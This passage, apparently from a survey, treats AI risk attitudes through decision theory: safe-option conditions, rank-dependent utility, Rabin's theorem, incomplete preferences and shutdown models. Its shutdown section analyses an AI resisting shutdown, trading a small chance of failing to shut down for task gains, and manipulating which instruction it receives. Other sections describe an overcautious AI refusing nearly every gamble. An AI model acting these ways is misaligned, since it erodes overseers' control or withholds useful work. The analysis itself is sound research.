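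Suppose a pessimistic person has u(x) = √x and g(p) = p². For an even chance of $36 or $100, the worst outcome contributes 6. The step up to $100 adds 4 units of utility with a weight of ¼, so the lottery's value is 7 and its certainty equivalent is $49. This person also has the Allais preferences, preferring A (value 1,000) to B (about 992) and D (about 22) to C (about 12).

The next table compares this person's certainty equivalents with those of the AI that maximises the expected fourth root of x.

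| Gamble | Pessimistic person | Fourth-root AI |
|---|---|---|
| 50% chance of $100, otherwise nothing | $6.25 | $6.25 |
| 80% chance of $100, otherwise nothing | $40.96 | $40.96 |
| 50% chance of $100, otherwise $36 | $49 | $61.98 |

The person and the AI agree exactly about every gamble between a prize and nothing, because both value a chance p of $100 at 100p⁴ dollars. A developer who tests only such gambles would conclude that the AI matches the person. But when the choice is between a sure $55 and a gamble with equal chances of $36 and $100, the person takes the $55 and the AI takes the gamble.

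### Comparing weighting functions

Suppose the human and the AI have the same utility function but different weighting functions, g for the human and h for the AI. The safe-option condition then holds exactly when h(p) ≤ g(p) for every p. If the AI's weights are never higher, each step up in the formula counts for no more than it does for the human, so no certainty equivalent can be higher. If h(p) is above g(p) for some p, the AI values a lottery that gives the better of two outcomes with that probability more than the human does. Exact agreement about a single fallback is enough to make g and h identical if the possible amounts fill a range around the fallback. For each probability strictly between 0 and 1, some choice of amounts then gives a gamble that the human finds exactly as good as the fallback. The AI must also find that gamble exactly as good, so its weight at that probability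 must equal the human's.

If the utility functions differ, write the AI's utility as φ(u). Cohen and Meilijson use a function L that measures how far φ is from being concave. Choose any two levels of the human's utility, move a fraction q of the way from the lower to the higher, and calculate what fraction of the AI's utility gain that covers. L(q) is the lowest such fraction over all pairs of levels, or the limit if there is no lowest. They prove that the safe-option condition holds for all lotteries with two outcomes exactly when

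h(p) ≤ L(g(p)) for every p.

L(q) is never above q, and equals q for every q exactly when φ is concave. Therefore, if h(p) is above g(p) at any probability p, the AI violates the condition for some lottery, and a more concave utility function can't make up for the higher weight. An expected-utility AI has h(p) = p, so it can't meet the condition for a pessimistic person if its utility is strictly increasing and amounts of money are continuous.

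Lower weights, however, can offset a less concave utility function. Suppose the human prefers the higher average payoff, while the AI has utility x² and weighting function p². The AI's utility function alone would lead it to seek risk, but its weights cancel this for an even chance of $100 or nothing, and its certainty equivalent is $50, the same as the human's. For an even chance of $36 or $100, the AI's certainty equivalent is about $59 and the human's is $68.

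Cohen and Meilijson also show that an AI can meet the condition for every lottery with two outcomes but fail it for a lottery with more. Their counterexample uses a function from probability theory that gives a gambler's best chance of reaching a target by betting on red or black in an unfair casino. This can't happen if the AI's weight is a convex function of the human's, as it is in the example with x² and p².

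### Aversion to spreads

The safe-option condition compares lotteries only with sure outcomes. A stronger condition compares two risky lotteries, and requires that if one spreads the other's outcomes further apart in a way that leaves the human indifferent between them, the AI must not prefer the more spread-out lottery. For a human who ranks lotteries by average payoff, such spreads are mean-preserving, which means they move probability outwards without changing the average.

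Under expected utility, the weaker and stronger requirements are equivalent, and both hold exactly when the AI's utility is an increasing concave function of the human's. Cohen gives the special case in which the human ranks lotteries by their averages. In that case, an expected-utility agent who prefers the average of every lottery to the lottery itself also dislikes every mean-preserving spread.

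Under rank-dependent utility, the requirements differ. Chew, Karni and Safra (1987), in *Risk aversion in the theory of expected utility with rank dependent probabilities*, prove that, for sufficiently smooth preferences, the stronger requirement holds exactly when the AI's utility is a concave function of the human's and its weighting function is a convex function of the human's. (They apply the weighting function to the chance of getting at most a given amount, so in their notation the AI's weighting function is a concave function of the human's.) An AI can fail either part and still meet the safe-option condition.

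Chateauneuf and colleagues give an example in which the weighting function is not convex. One lottery gives $0, $2,000, $2,000 or $4,000, and another gives $0, $1,000, $3,000 or $4,000, with equal chances in each. Both average $2,000, but the second is more spread out. Suppose the AI has utility x and puts weights of 0.1, 0.45 and 0.6 on probabilities of ¼, ½ and ¾. Its certainty equivalents are $1,400 for the first lottery and $1,600 for the second, so it prefers the second. If its weights are never higher than the probabilities, it still prefers $2,000 for certain to either lottery.

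The AI with utility x² and weighting function p² fails the other part. It never values a gamble above its average, but it values an even chance of $10 or $50 at about $26 and an even chance of $0 or $60 at $30. When no sure amount is available, it therefore chooses the riskier gamble, although both have the same average. Chateauneuf and Cohen showed in 1994 that an agent can prefer the average of every lottery to the lottery itself without having a concave utility function, but it must be pessimistic.

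It isn't obvious that an AI should dislike every mean-preserving spread. Cohen discusses a lottery that gives plus or minus $1,000 in 99.6% of cases, nothing in 0.2%, and plus or minus $2 million in 0.2%. A mean-preserving spread of this lottery replaces the $1,000 gains and losses with zero but doubles the chances of winning and of losing $2 million. Cohen suggests that many people who prefer a gamble's average to the gamble itself would still choose the spread, because it makes the result less variable in nearly every case. A risk-averse agent who maximises expected utility can't choose it.

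Quiggin proposed a requirement between the two. It covers only spreads in which the added risk never offsets the existing risk, so any extra gains come where the agent already does well. Chateauneuf and colleagues prove that a rank-dependent agent dislikes all such spreads exactly when its index of pessimism is at least its index of greediness. For a smooth utility function, greediness is the highest ratio of an extra dollar's value when the agent is richer to its value when the agent is poorer. Pessimism is the smallest factor by which the agent's weights multiply the odds against winning. An agent that always at least doubles those odds can therefore have a partly convex utility function and still dislike these spreads, as long as an extra dollar is never worth more than twice as much to it when it is richer.

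### Betweenness and weighted utility

Under rank-dependent utility, a mixture of two equally good lotteries can be worse than both. The pessimistic person with u(x) = √x and g(p) = p² is indifferent between $25, a 70.7% chance of $100 with nothing otherwise, and a 40.8% chance of $100 with $16 otherwise. But this person values a coin toss between the two gambles at only $22.85. An expected-utility AI that is indifferent between $25 and each gamble must also be indifferent between $25 and the coin toss, so it can't agree exactly with this person even when the only alternative to a gamble is a sure $25.

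Betweenness rules this out by placing every mixture of two lotteries between them in the ranking. The simplest theory that satisfies betweenness but can violate independence is Soo Hong Chew's weighted utility. Besides a utility u(x), each outcome has a positive weight w(x), and the value of a lottery p is

Σ p(x)w(x)u(x) / Σ p(x)w(x).

If getting nothing has twice the weight of any other outcome, for example, the agent evaluates a lottery as if the odds of getting nothing were double their true value. This can produce the Allais preferences. If the utility of nothing is 0, that of $1 million is 1 and that of $5 million is 1.15, then A has a value of 1 and B about 0.995, while C has a value of about 0.058 and D about 0.061.

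Let f be a fallback, with u(f) set to 0. The denominator is always positive, so the human prefers p to f exactly when Σ p(x)w(x)u(x) is positive. That sum is the expected utility of p for an AI with utility w(x)u(x). So the human agrees exactly with this AI about when to choose the fallback, even though only the AI maximises expected utility.

If both agents maximise expected utility, and some outcomes are better than the fallback and some are worse, exact agreement about the fallback implies full agreement. That implication fails in this example. With the sure million as the fallback, the human's utilities become −1, 0 and 0.15, and the matching AI has utilities −2, 0 and 0.15. This AI agrees with the human about every choice between a lottery and the sure million, including the choice between A and B. But the AI prefers C to D, while the human prefers D to C.

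The AI can also be too willing to gamble when the alternative is a sure outcome other than shutdown. Suppose that, in the example of treating a patient or shutting down, the human assigns utility 10 to a cure, 5 to minor help, 0 to shutdown and −10 to harm, and gives harm a weight of 2 and everything else a weight of 1. The AI that matches this human on shutdown has utilities 10, 5, 0 and −20. Both prefer a gamble between cure and harm to shutdown when the chance of a cure is above two thirds. If that chance is 85%, the gamble is worth about 4.8 to the human and 5.5 to the AI. Minor help is worth 5 to both, so the human prefers minor help for certain and the AI prefers the gamble.

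Each fallback thus requires a different AI. Weighted utility is a special case of betweenness preferences, which Scholz and Troccoli Moretti (2026), in *Partition Dependent Expected Utility*, describe as expected utility with a utility function that can change from one indifference class to another. The AI copies the function for the class that contains the fallback and uses it for every lottery.

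The one-way safe-option condition is easier to meet. With finitely many outcomes, the ratio test from the fallback section works for each sure outcome f if we replace the human's utility with w(x)(u(x) − u(f)). If u and w are smooth and the range of money is bounded, an AI with exponential utility passes the test for every f when its coefficient of risk aversion is high enough. The same approach fails for a pessimistic rank-dependent human because of how such a person treats small gambles.

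### First-order risk aversion

Suppose an agent faces an even chance of gaining or losing t dollars. If the agent maximises expected utility with a smooth utility function, the risk premium is roughly proportional to t² for small t, so halving the stakes cuts it to a quarter. *First order versus second order risk aversion* (Segal and Spivak, 1990) distinguishes this from first-order risk aversion, in which the premium is proportional to t.

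Pessimistic rank-dependent agents can be risk-averse in this way. Chateauneuf and colleagues give a family of weighting functions that multiply the odds against winning by a fixed number. When that number is 2, g(p) = p/(2 − p), and an even chance of winning gets a weight of one third. If the utility of x dollars is x, an even chance of gaining or losing t dollars is worth −t + ⅓ · 2t = −t/3. This agent would pay up to a third of the stake to avoid the gamble, however small the stake.

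An expected-utility AI with Arrow–Pratt coefficient r would pay only about rt²/2 to avoid a gamble with stake t. If r is 0.01, the AI is less cautious than the person about stakes below roughly $67. For a $10 stake, the person would pay $3.33 to avoid the gamble and the AI only about 50 cents. If avoiding it costs $2, the person pays and the AI gambles, which violates the safe-option condition. Raising r shrinks this range of stakes but never eliminates it.

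The AI and the human disagree about some small gambles at almost every wealth level. Suppose the human prefers the average of every gamble to the gamble itself, and at every wealth level would pay at least kt to avoid an even chance of gaining or losing t, for some positive k and small enough t. An AI that meets the safe-option condition must also prefer averages, so its utility function must be concave. A strictly increasing concave function has a positive slope at every interior wealth level, except at most countably many kinks. Where there is no kink, the gamble lowers the AI's expected utility by an amount that becomes negligible compared with t as t shrinks, while paying kt/2 lowers it by roughly kt/2 times the slope. For small enough t, the AI therefore prefers the gamble to paying kt/2 to avoid it, although the human would pay.

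A kink in the AI's utility function can make it cautious enough at one wealth level. In *First-order risk aversion and non-differentiability* (1996), Segal and Spivak connect first-order risk aversion with kinks in local utility functions, which approximate an agent's preferences near a given lottery. For the person who doubles the odds against winning, an AI with a kink at a fallback f meets the one-way fallback condition if it counts each dollar lost four times as heavily as a dollar gained. Since g(p) is at least p/2 and 1 − g(p) is at most 2(1 − p), the person's value for a lottery exceeds the fallback by at least half the average gain minus twice the average loss. The AI gambles only if the average gain is more than four times the average loss, and in that case the person prefers the gamble too.

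This AI is too cautious. It rejects an even chance of losing $10 or gaining $30, which the person would accept. More importantly, its kink stays in the same place when the person's wealth changes, so the AI then takes small gambles that the person would refuse.

Different beliefs cause a similar problem. Cohen and Meilijson point out that if two expected-utility agents assign different probabilities to events, neither can be more risk-averse than the other. Suppose the AI thinks the chance of rain is 60% and the human thinks it is 50%. A bet that wins $1 if it rains and loses $1.20 otherwise has an average payoff of 12 cents according to the AI and −10 cents according to the human. If the AI's utility function has no kink at its current wealth, then however concave that function is, the AI accepts the bet and the human refuses it when the stakes are small enough.

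### Rabin's calibration theorem

Developers could make the AI as cautious as the person only from some minimum stake upwards, but it would then be extremely cautious about larger stakes. Suppose the AI has exponential utility and, like the person who doubles the odds against winning, would pay a third of a dollar to avoid an even chance of gaining or losing $1. Its coefficient of risk aversion must be about 0.72 per dollar. It will then refuse a bet with an even chance of losing 97 cents or winning any amount of money, however large.

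Matthew Rabin proved in *Risk Aversion and Expected-Utility Theory* (2000) that the problem applies to concave utility functions in general. As shown earlier, an agent with concave utility who always refuses an even chance of losing $10 or gaining $11 must also refuse an even chance of losing $231 or gaining any amount. A more careful calculation lowers that loss to $100.

Let c be the utility the agent would lose by losing $10. Because it refuses the bet, gaining $11 is worth at most c. It would also refuse if it were $11 richer, so the second $11 is worth no more than the last $10 of the first $11. Since utility is concave, those $10 are worth at most 10/11 of the first $11. Each further $11 is likewise worth at most 10/11 of the one before, so all possible gains together are worth at most c(1 + 10/11 + (10/11)² + …) = 11c.

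Losing $10 lowers the agent's utility by more as its wealth falls. If the agent were $20 poorer, it would still refuse an even chance of losing $10 or gaining $11, so losing another $10 would lower its utility by at least as much as gaining $11 would raise it. By concavity, that gain would be worth at least 1.1c, where c is the utility lost with the first $10. The utility lost with a further $10 thus rises by at least a tenth with every $20 lost. A loss of $100 lowers utility by at least 2c(1 + 1.1 + 1.21 + 1.331 + 1.4641), or about 12.2c, which is more than any gain could add. Multiplying every amount by ten shows that an agent who always refuses an even chance of losing $100 or gaining $110 must also refuse an even chance of losing $1,000 or gaining any amount.

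Experiments have found risk aversion over even smaller amounts. Clatterbuck and colleagues describe a 2002 study by Charles Holt and Susan Laury in which people made ten choices between a safer and a riskier lottery. In the fifth choice, the safer lottery paid $2.00 or $1.60 with equal chances, and the riskier one paid $3.85 or $0.10. Participants who went by average payoff would take the riskier lottery, but 56–81% of participants, depending on the condition, were risk-averse and kept choosing the safer one for longer. If an expected-utility AI with concave utility copies that preference for the safer lottery at every level of wealth, the value of an extra dollar must fall by at least 19% with every additional $3.75 of wealth. The AI must then refuse a bet with an even chance of losing $20 or winning, however large the gain.

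James Cox and Vjollca Sadiraj object that Rabin's theorem applies to expected utility of wealth but not of income, as Laura Schechter reports in a 2006 paper also titled *Risk Aversion and Expected-Utility Theory*. If utility depends on gains and losses from current wealth, one function with a kink at zero can explain why someone refuses small bets at every level of wealth without being extremely cautious about large ones. This kink moves with the person's wealth, unlike the AI's fixed kink. But an AI with this kind of utility function can rank the same final amounts differently depending on where it starts. It maximises expected utility at each starting point, but not with a single utility function over final wealth, which Rabin's theorem assumes.

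Abandoning expected utility altogether may not be enough either. *Calibration Results for Non‐Expected Utility Theories* (Safra and Segal, 2008) shows that arguments like Rabin's also apply to general non-expected-utility theories. The rank-dependent explanation faces a difficulty because wealth is usually uncertain. With known wealth, the person who doubles the odds against winning values the bet of losing $10 or gaining $11 at −$3 and refuses it. But suppose their wealth is equally likely to be any of ten amounts more than $21 apart, and the bet's outcome is independent of their wealth. The bet then raises the value of their position by about 11 cents, so they accept it. If people refuse small bets even when their wealth is this uncertain, a weighting function like this one does not explain why.

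### Theories and conditions

The table shows what each condition requires or implies under different theories. Throughout, outcomes are amounts of money that fill a bounded range around the fallback, both agents strictly prefer more money, and utility and weighting functions are continuous. In the third row, u and w are also smooth. In the third and fourth rows, the human violates independence.

| Human | AI | One-way safe-option condition | Two-way safe-option condition | Two-way fallback condition |
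|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expected utility | Expected utility | AI's utility is an increasing concave function of the human's | Full agreement | Full agreement |
| Rank-dependent utility | Rank-dependent utility with the same u | AI's weights are never higher | Full agreement | Full agreement |
| Weighted utility | Expected utility | Possible if the AI is cautious enough | Impossible | Possible with utility w(x)(u(x) − u(f)) |
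| Pessimistic rank-dependent utility | Expected utility | Impossible | Impossible | Impossible |
| Any theory with certainty equivalents | Any theory with certainty equivalents | AI's certainty equivalents are never higher | Full agreement | Agreement about the fallback, but not necessarily about anything else |

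## Human preferences with gaps or absolute limits

The theories in the previous section assume that people can compare any two lotteries, and that a gain can always justify some small enough chance of a loss. Neither is true of everyone. Someone may have no settled preference between a gamble and a sure amount of money, which violates completeness. Someone else may refuse any chance of losing a child, whatever the reward, which violates continuity.

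### More than one utility function

Suppose a person wavers between two ways of valuing x dollars, √x and ln(1 + x). A bet that pays $100 or nothing with equal chances is worth a sure $25 by the square root and $9.05 by the logarithm. The person prefers a sure $30 to the bet, and the bet to a sure $5, because both functions rank them that way. For sure amounts between $9.05 and $25, the functions disagree, and the person has no preference. This differs from indifference, because someone who was indifferent between a sure $15 and the bet would prefer a sure $16 to the bet, but this person cannot compare $16 with the bet either.

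Dubra and colleagues proved that incomplete preferences that satisfy the other axioms can be represented this way, by unanimous agreement among a set of utility functions. Their theorem covers outcomes that form a compact metric space, such as a finite list or the amounts from $0 to $100. More than one set can represent the same preferences. For example, adding √x + ln(1 + x) to the two functions above as a third changes no preference, because the sum favours a lottery whenever both functions do. McCarthy and colleagues proved that a continuity axiom about mixtures guarantees such a set when the space of lotteries has countably many dimensions, but not when it has uncountably many.

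The same set can also represent an AI's uncertainty about which utility function a person has. In that case the person's preferences are complete, and the AI can narrow the set by asking questions. If the person prefers the bet to a sure $15, the AI can rule out the logarithmic function. When the person has a gap in their preferences, they may choose the bet today and the money tomorrow, and the AI learns nothing about which function is right.

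The safe-option condition does not determine what the AI chooses in a gap. The person weakly prefers a sure amount to the bet only if the amount is at least $25, so an AI that values the bet at $20 can choose the bet over a sure $15 without violating the condition.

### Consistency and Caution

In 2010 the economists Itzhak Gilboa, Fabio Maccheroni, Massimo Marinacci and David Schmeidler proposed two axioms for completing such preferences. If the human's preferences are the incomplete ones and the AI's the complete ones, the axioms are:

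- Consistency: if p ≽ᴴ q, then p ≽ᴬ q.
- Caution: if p ≽ᴴ x is false, then x ≽ᴬ p.

Under Consistency, the AI keeps every ranking the person has settled. Under Caution, it takes a sure outcome unless the person finds the gamble at least as good, so it has to take the $15.

Gilboa and his co-authors wrote these axioms for bets with unknown probabilities. Their decision maker has one utility function but considers several probability distributions, and has a settled preference only when all of them support it. Together with standard axioms, Consistency and Caution imply that the completed preferences rank options by their lowest expected utility. Suppose a person with utility √x knows only that the chance of rain is between 40% and 60%. A bet that pays $100 if it rains has an expected utility between 4 and 6. The completed preferences rank it by the lower figure, 4, which makes it equal to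 a sure $16.

Consistency is the weak form of one-way agreement on all pairs. It leaves an expected-utility AI almost no freedom when the person's preferences are complete, but more when they have gaps. By Farkas' lemma, an expected-utility AI satisfies Consistency for the person in the example exactly when its utility function is a√x + b ln(1 + x) + c, where a, b ≥ 0 and c is any constant.

Such an AI cannot also satisfy Caution unless it is indifferent between all lotteries. Caution requires it to value the $100 bet at no more than $9.05. The bet and a sure $9.05 have equal expected utility under the logarithm, but the bet has more under the square root, so an AI with a positive a values the bet at more than $9.05. For an even chance of $1 or nothing, the square root gives the lower value, 25 cents compared with 41 cents under the logarithm, and the same argument rules out a positive b.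 An AI that satisfies both axioms and prefers more money to less must therefore violate independence.

### Cautious expected utility

Cerreia-Vioglio, Dillenberger and Ortoleva (2015), in *Cautious Expected Utility and the Certainty Effect*, give a rule of this kind for lotteries with known probabilities. The agent calculates a lottery's certainty equivalent under each utility function in the set and values the lottery at the lowest of these.

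For an AI that prefers more money and has a certainty equivalent for every lottery, Consistency and Caution imply this rule. Let m(p) be the lowest certainty equivalent that any utility function in the set gives p. If a sure amount x is no higher than m(p), every utility function in the set ranks p at least as high as x. By Consistency the AI does too, so its certainty equivalent for p is at least m(p). If x is higher than m(p), some utility function in the set ranks x above p, and by Caution the AI chooses x. Its certainty equivalent is therefore also at most m(p), so it equals m(p). Cerreia-Vioglio and colleagues likewise show that the rule can come from a "cautious" completion of incomplete preferences.

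Cautious expected utility is also the most risk-tolerant rule that meets the safe-option condition for every utility function in the set. Under this condition, the AI's certainty equivalent for a lottery can't be higher than the person's. An AI that meets it for all the functions can therefore value p at no more than m(p), which is exactly the value under cautious expected utility.

| Gamble | Value by √x | Value by ln(1 + x) | Cautious value |
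|---|---|---|---|
| 50% chance of $100, otherwise nothing | $25 | $9.05 | $9.05 |
| 50% chance of $100, otherwise $36 | $64 | $60.13 | $60.13 |
| 50% chance of $1, otherwise nothing | $0.25 | $0.41 | $0.25 |
| 5% chance of $100, otherwise nothing | $0.25 | $0.26 | $0.25 |
| 10% chance of $15, otherwise nothing | $0.15 | $0.32 | $0.15 |

Neither function always gives the lower value, so an AI that copied one of them would break the condition for the other. The rule compares values in dollars because utility scales are arbitrary. An AI that used the lowest expected utility instead could change its choices if someone multiplied √x by 100.

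This AI takes a sure $15 over an even chance of $100, but prefers a 5% chance of $100 to a 10% chance of $15. The second pair is the first pair mixed with a 90% chance of nothing, so the AI violates independence in the same direction as people with the Allais preferences. It can violate independence only in favour of certainty. If the AI ranks a gamble at least as high as a sure amount, so does every function in the set. Every function still ranks them that way after both options are mixed with the same third lottery, so the AI does too. This property, negative certainty independence, is the main axiom in the 2015 paper.

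When the set represents the AI's uncertainty about a person with complete preferences, the rule protects that person only in choices that include a sure amount. If the person's true utility is ln(1 + x), the person prefers the 10% chance of $15 to the 5% chance of $100, but the AI picks the 5% chance of $100.

The rule also doesn't weight the functions by plausibility. Adding a function to the set can lower the AI's valuations but never raise them. If the set also includes the tenth root of x, the AI's value for the $100 bet falls from $9.05 to about 10 cents. If a developer includes every conceivable utility function to be safe, the AI will refuse almost every gamble.

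Caution can make people favour what they already own. Suppose someone thinks a mug is worth between $5 and $10 and trades only when sure to gain. They won't pay $6 for the mug, but if they already own it, they won't sell it for $9 either. Economists call this the endowment effect. Cerreia-Vioglio, Dillenberger and Ortoleva (2024) connect it with a model of caution in *Caution and reference effects*.

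### Outcomes that no gain can justify

More than one ordinary utility function is needed to describe a person with gaps in their preferences, but ordinary utility functions can still do it. They can't describe a person who refuses every chance of some catastrophe. Suppose a plan gives an expected-utility AI a gain of G over the fallback if it succeeds and a loss of L if it ends in catastrophe. If the chance of catastrophe is p, the AI prefers the plan when (1 − p)G > pL, that is, when p < G/(G + L). If G is 1 and L is a million, the AI accepts any chance below about one in a million. A larger L lowers this limit, but no finite L lowers it to zero.

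Such an AI can meet the fallback condition for this person only if it prefers no outcome to the fallback. If it did prefer one, it would also prefer a plan that gave that outcome but carried a tiny chance of catastrophe, and the person would refuse that plan. Under the safe-option condition, the same holds with any safe outcome (any outcome other than the catastrophe) in place of the fallback, so the AI must be indifferent between all safe outcomes, even $0 and $100.

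*Beyond Scalar Rewards* expresses the person's attitude in an axiom called Safety First. Let d be the catastrophe, and let p and q be any lotteries that give it no chance. For every ε above zero,

q ≻ εd + (1 − ε)p.

The paper keeps completeness, transitivity and independence for all lotteries, but requires continuity only among safe ones. Preferences with these properties can be represented by two levels of utility. Each safe outcome x has the pair (0, u(x)), and the catastrophe has (−1, 0). A lottery's pair is the probability-weighted average of the pairs of its outcomes. The agent prefers the lottery with the higher first number, and compares the second numbers only when the first are equal.

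For example, suppose a cure has utility 10, minor help 5 and doing nothing 0. A treatment with a 1% chance of catastrophe that otherwise cures the patient has the pair (−0.01, 9.9). A treatment with the same risk that otherwise gives minor help has (−0.01, 4.95), and doing nothing has (0, 0). The agent ranks doing nothing first, the treatment that might cure second and the treatment that might give minor help third. Changing the catastrophe's second number from 0 to minus a billion would not change any preference, because lotteries that tie on the first number have the same chance of catastrophe.

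A two-level AI can meet the safe-option condition for this person without being indifferent between safe outcomes. It does so if it gives first priority to avoiding the same catastrophe and its utility for safe outcomes is an increasing concave function of the person's. Both the AI and the person then prefer any safe outcome to a gamble with a chance of catastrophe, and Pratt's theorem covers gambles with no such chance.

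*Beyond Scalar Rewards* also studies AIs that act repeatedly. An AI that maximises reward subject to a limit on risk may have to choose actions at random, and its best policy may depend on where it starts. The paper proves that an AI with ranked levels has a best policy that involves no random choices and is the same for every starting point. The proof assumes that the AI discounts the future at every level, so it does not cover the Safety First model, which does not discount the chance of catastrophe.

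### When every option carries some risk

Two options rarely carry exactly the same chance of catastrophe, so a two-level AI would almost never consider ordinary benefits. Suppose one drug cures 90% of patients and has a 1.1 in a billion chance of causing a catastrophe, while another cures 10% and has a 1 in a billion chance. The AI would choose the second drug, and it would spend a hospital's whole budget to reduce the chance of catastrophe by one in a trillion. *Beyond Scalar Rewards* acknowledges that ranked objectives suit only goals that people would not trade off, and that such cases may be uncommon.

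Benavoli and colleagues raise the same problem with an AI whose highest rule is not to kill. Driving always carries some chance of killing someone, so the AI might refuse to take the car to fetch coffee. They reply that absolute priority works better for a narrow rule such as obeying a shutdown instruction, because the instruction is clear and people can prepare for its consequences, as they do by having a pilot ready when an aircraft's autopilot switches off. This argument applies to shutdown but does little to solve the problem for a broad rule against causing deaths.

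Barrington (2023), in *Absolutist AI*, keeps the two levels but rounds values on the first. The AI estimates an act's expected violation of a duty, such as the expected number of people it kills, and rounds this to the nearest multiple of some number n. If n is 0.1, a 1% chance of killing one person rounds to zero, so the AI can weigh that risk against ordinary benefits. A 1% chance of killing 1,000 people amounts to ten expected deaths, so it remains forbidden if a safe option exists. Barrington rounds the expected violation rather than the probability because rounding small probabilities to zero would ignore both risks.

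Rounding small probabilities to zero violates independence. In Barrington's example, Ronnie has a duty not to kill, and aims a revolver at Amber. One of its 100 chambers is loaded. If that chamber is in line, pulling the trigger kills Amber but saves many other people. Otherwise, it only frightens her. Ronnie would not pull the trigger if he knew the chamber in line was loaded, or if he knew it was empty. But when he doesn't know, the 1% chance of killing her rounds to zero, and he pulls the trigger to save the others. Barrington accepts this result, and answers the argument about trades that end in a certain loss by saying that an agent with absolute duties does not judge acts by their outcomes alone.

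The AI's choices also change abruptly at the rounding boundaries. With n at 0.1, no benefit can justify raising the chance of killing one person from 4.9% to 5.1%, but a large enough benefit can justify raising it from 5.1% to 14.9%. Small risks can also add up. A hundred acts that each carry an independent 1% chance of killing someone have a 63% chance of killing at least one person. Barrington suggests rounding more finely after the AI has taken some risk, so the AI would have to keep track of its past risks.

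Barrington proposes training such an AI by punishing it for taking unacceptable risks, even when they turn out well. For example, the AI would be wrong to prescribe a painkiller with a 50% chance of killing the patient, even if the drug cures the headache. Another option is to train a separate module to veto dangerous acts.

An AI that rounds suits someone who thinks small enough risks don't matter, but it still breaks the fallback condition for a person who refuses every chance of catastrophe.

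### Assisting a person with incomplete preferences

According to the title of Benavoli and colleagues' paper, AI safety requires uncertainty, incomplete preferences and non-Archimedean utilities. Utilities are non-Archimedean if no amount of one good can make up for a loss of another, as in the two-level representation.

Their results give the most support to the claim about uncertainty. In their model, a robot defers to a human who makes mistakes only if it is uncertain about the human's utility function. They also ran 1,000 simulations in which a robot learned a utility function from 30 noisy comparisons. A robot that used only its single best estimate never deferred, while robots that represented their uncertainty, even approximately, sometimes did. But this result assumes that the robot's only goal is to maximise the human's utility. In the paper's own shutdown model, the AI obeys because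 of a built-in priority and does not need to be uncertain.

One model of incomplete preferences gives a rational person two utility functions that can rank options differently. When they do, the person chooses by combining the functions with a weight that varies randomly between choices. Suppose a new option is better than the status quo by 4 on one function and worse by 3 on the other, and the weight on the first function averages 0.5 with a standard deviation of 0.1. The person will choose the new option about 76% of the time. A robot that assumes complete preferences treats the other 24% of choices as mistakes, and if it is also certain of the person's utilities, it stops deferring to the person.

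Benavoli and colleagues conclude that people must be able to say that two options are incomparable, and that the robot must learn several utility functions. They claim that deferring to a rational human is then never dominated, meaning that no other action is better on every function. This is true when the robot knows the functions, but it doesn't guarantee that the robot will defer. If the human can't compare the robot's proposal with the status quo, acting without asking isn't dominated either, so the robot may choose it.

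When the robot is uncertain, the claim is false. Suppose a customer-service worker cares about the company's money and the customer's goodwill, and cannot trade one off against the other. The robot's proposal is equally likely to gain 10 in money and lose 1 in goodwill, or to lose 1 in money and gain 10 in goodwill. The worker knows which outcome would occur but cannot rank either one against the status quo, and so keeps the status quo, as the paper assumes. Deferring therefore gains 0 in both money and goodwill. Acting without asking gains an average of 4.5 in each, so it dominates deferring.

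The proof applies Jensen's inequality to each function separately, as if the human's choice always gave the higher value on each. But a person who keeps the status quo whenever the options are incomparable gets the lower value on one function in those cases. The claim also fails for the normal distributions the paper uses. If the gains on the two functions are independent, each with a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 1, deferring is worth about 0.91 on each function and acting is worth 1.

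The paper therefore does not establish that deference requires incomplete preferences. Its results show that a robot that assumes complete preferences may still defer if it is uncertain about the human's utilities. The argument about forced choices is still a reason to let people say they can't compare two options, since a robot would otherwise mistake gaps in their preferences for errors.

### Shutdown instructions

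In the shutdown model, a human tells the AI either to shut down or to stay on. Benavoli and colleagues require that the AI never block a shutdown when told to shut down, and never cause one when told to stay on. They also require its preferences between tasks to be independent of its preferences about shutdown, which makes its utility the sum of a task part and a shutdown part.

They prove that the shutdown part has to depend on the instruction. A fixed value for shutting down can't work, because the AI must prefer shutdown strongly enough to outweigh any task when told to shut down, and prefer staying on just as strongly otherwise. An AI trained on people's choices without a record of their instructions would learn whichever preference was more common, so it would tend either to resist shutdown or to cause it. They suggest building in the shutdown part and learning only the value of tasks.

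Their solution adds a finite bonus γ to the AI's utility whenever it follows the instruction. If γ is larger than the greatest possible difference in task value, the AI meets all three requirements. They also prove that a two-level utility, with obedience first and the task second, gives the same preferences over the model's options. So within this model, solving the shutdown problem does not require non-Archimedean utilities.

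Benavoli and colleagues argue for two levels of utility because, if the number of tasks is unlimited, the tasks can outweigh any finite bonus γ for following the instruction. For example, if each task can add as much as 10 utility and γ is 100, eleven tasks can outweigh the bonus. An infinite γ would give every option that follows the instruction infinite utility, so the AI could not compare tasks. Two levels avoid both problems, but a finite bonus is enough if there is a known limit on the number of tasks or if their total value is bounded.

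Risk gives a stronger reason for two levels, but the model leaves it out, because each option is certain either to follow the shutdown instruction or not to follow it. Suppose γ is 100 and the AI can gain 10 in task value by doing something that might make it fail to shut down when told to. It will accept any chance of failure below 10%. A larger γ lowers this threshold but never to zero, while a two-level AI accepts no added chance of failure. Non-Archimedean utilities are therefore necessary for a person who would accept no added risk of a failed shutdown, but not for someone who would accept a small one.

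Neither version stops the AI from trying to influence which instruction it receives. Following either instruction earns the same bonus, so if the AI can achieve more by staying on, it prefers to be told to stay on. Benavoli and colleagues mention the philosopher Elliott Thornley's related point that an AI that plans ahead may give something up now to manipulate its shutdown button later. Their model does not include time, so it does not cover this.

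## Unanimity and veto among many people

When an AI acts for several people, the rule that it must take the safe option whenever the human prefers it can mean whenever everyone prefers it (unanimity) or whenever at least one person does (veto). Unanimity is the weaker requirement, because it leaves the AI free to choose when people disagree. But even unanimity determines the form of the AI's utility function if it applies to all pairs of lotteries.

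### Harsanyi's theorem

Harsanyi (1955), in *Cardinal Welfare, Individualistic Ethics, and Interpersonal Comparisons of Utility*, proved the main result for a society, whose place the AI takes here. Suppose n people and an AI all maximise expected utility, with utility functions u₁ to uₙ for the people and v for the AI. If the AI weakly prefers p to q whenever every person does, then there are weights aᵢ ≥ 0 and a constant c such that

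v(x) = a₁u₁(x) + … + aₙuₙ(x) + c for every outcome x.

In *Weymark's Statement of Harsanyi's Social Aggregation Theorem*, Pivato explains how the signs of the weights depend on the axiom. Harsanyi originally required only that the AI be indifferent whenever everyone is, which allows negative weights. An AI that wants the opposite of whatever Ann and Bob want meets that requirement. Weak unanimity makes the weights zero or positive. They are all positive if the AI must also strictly prefer p to q whenever everyone finds p at least as good as q and someone finds it better.

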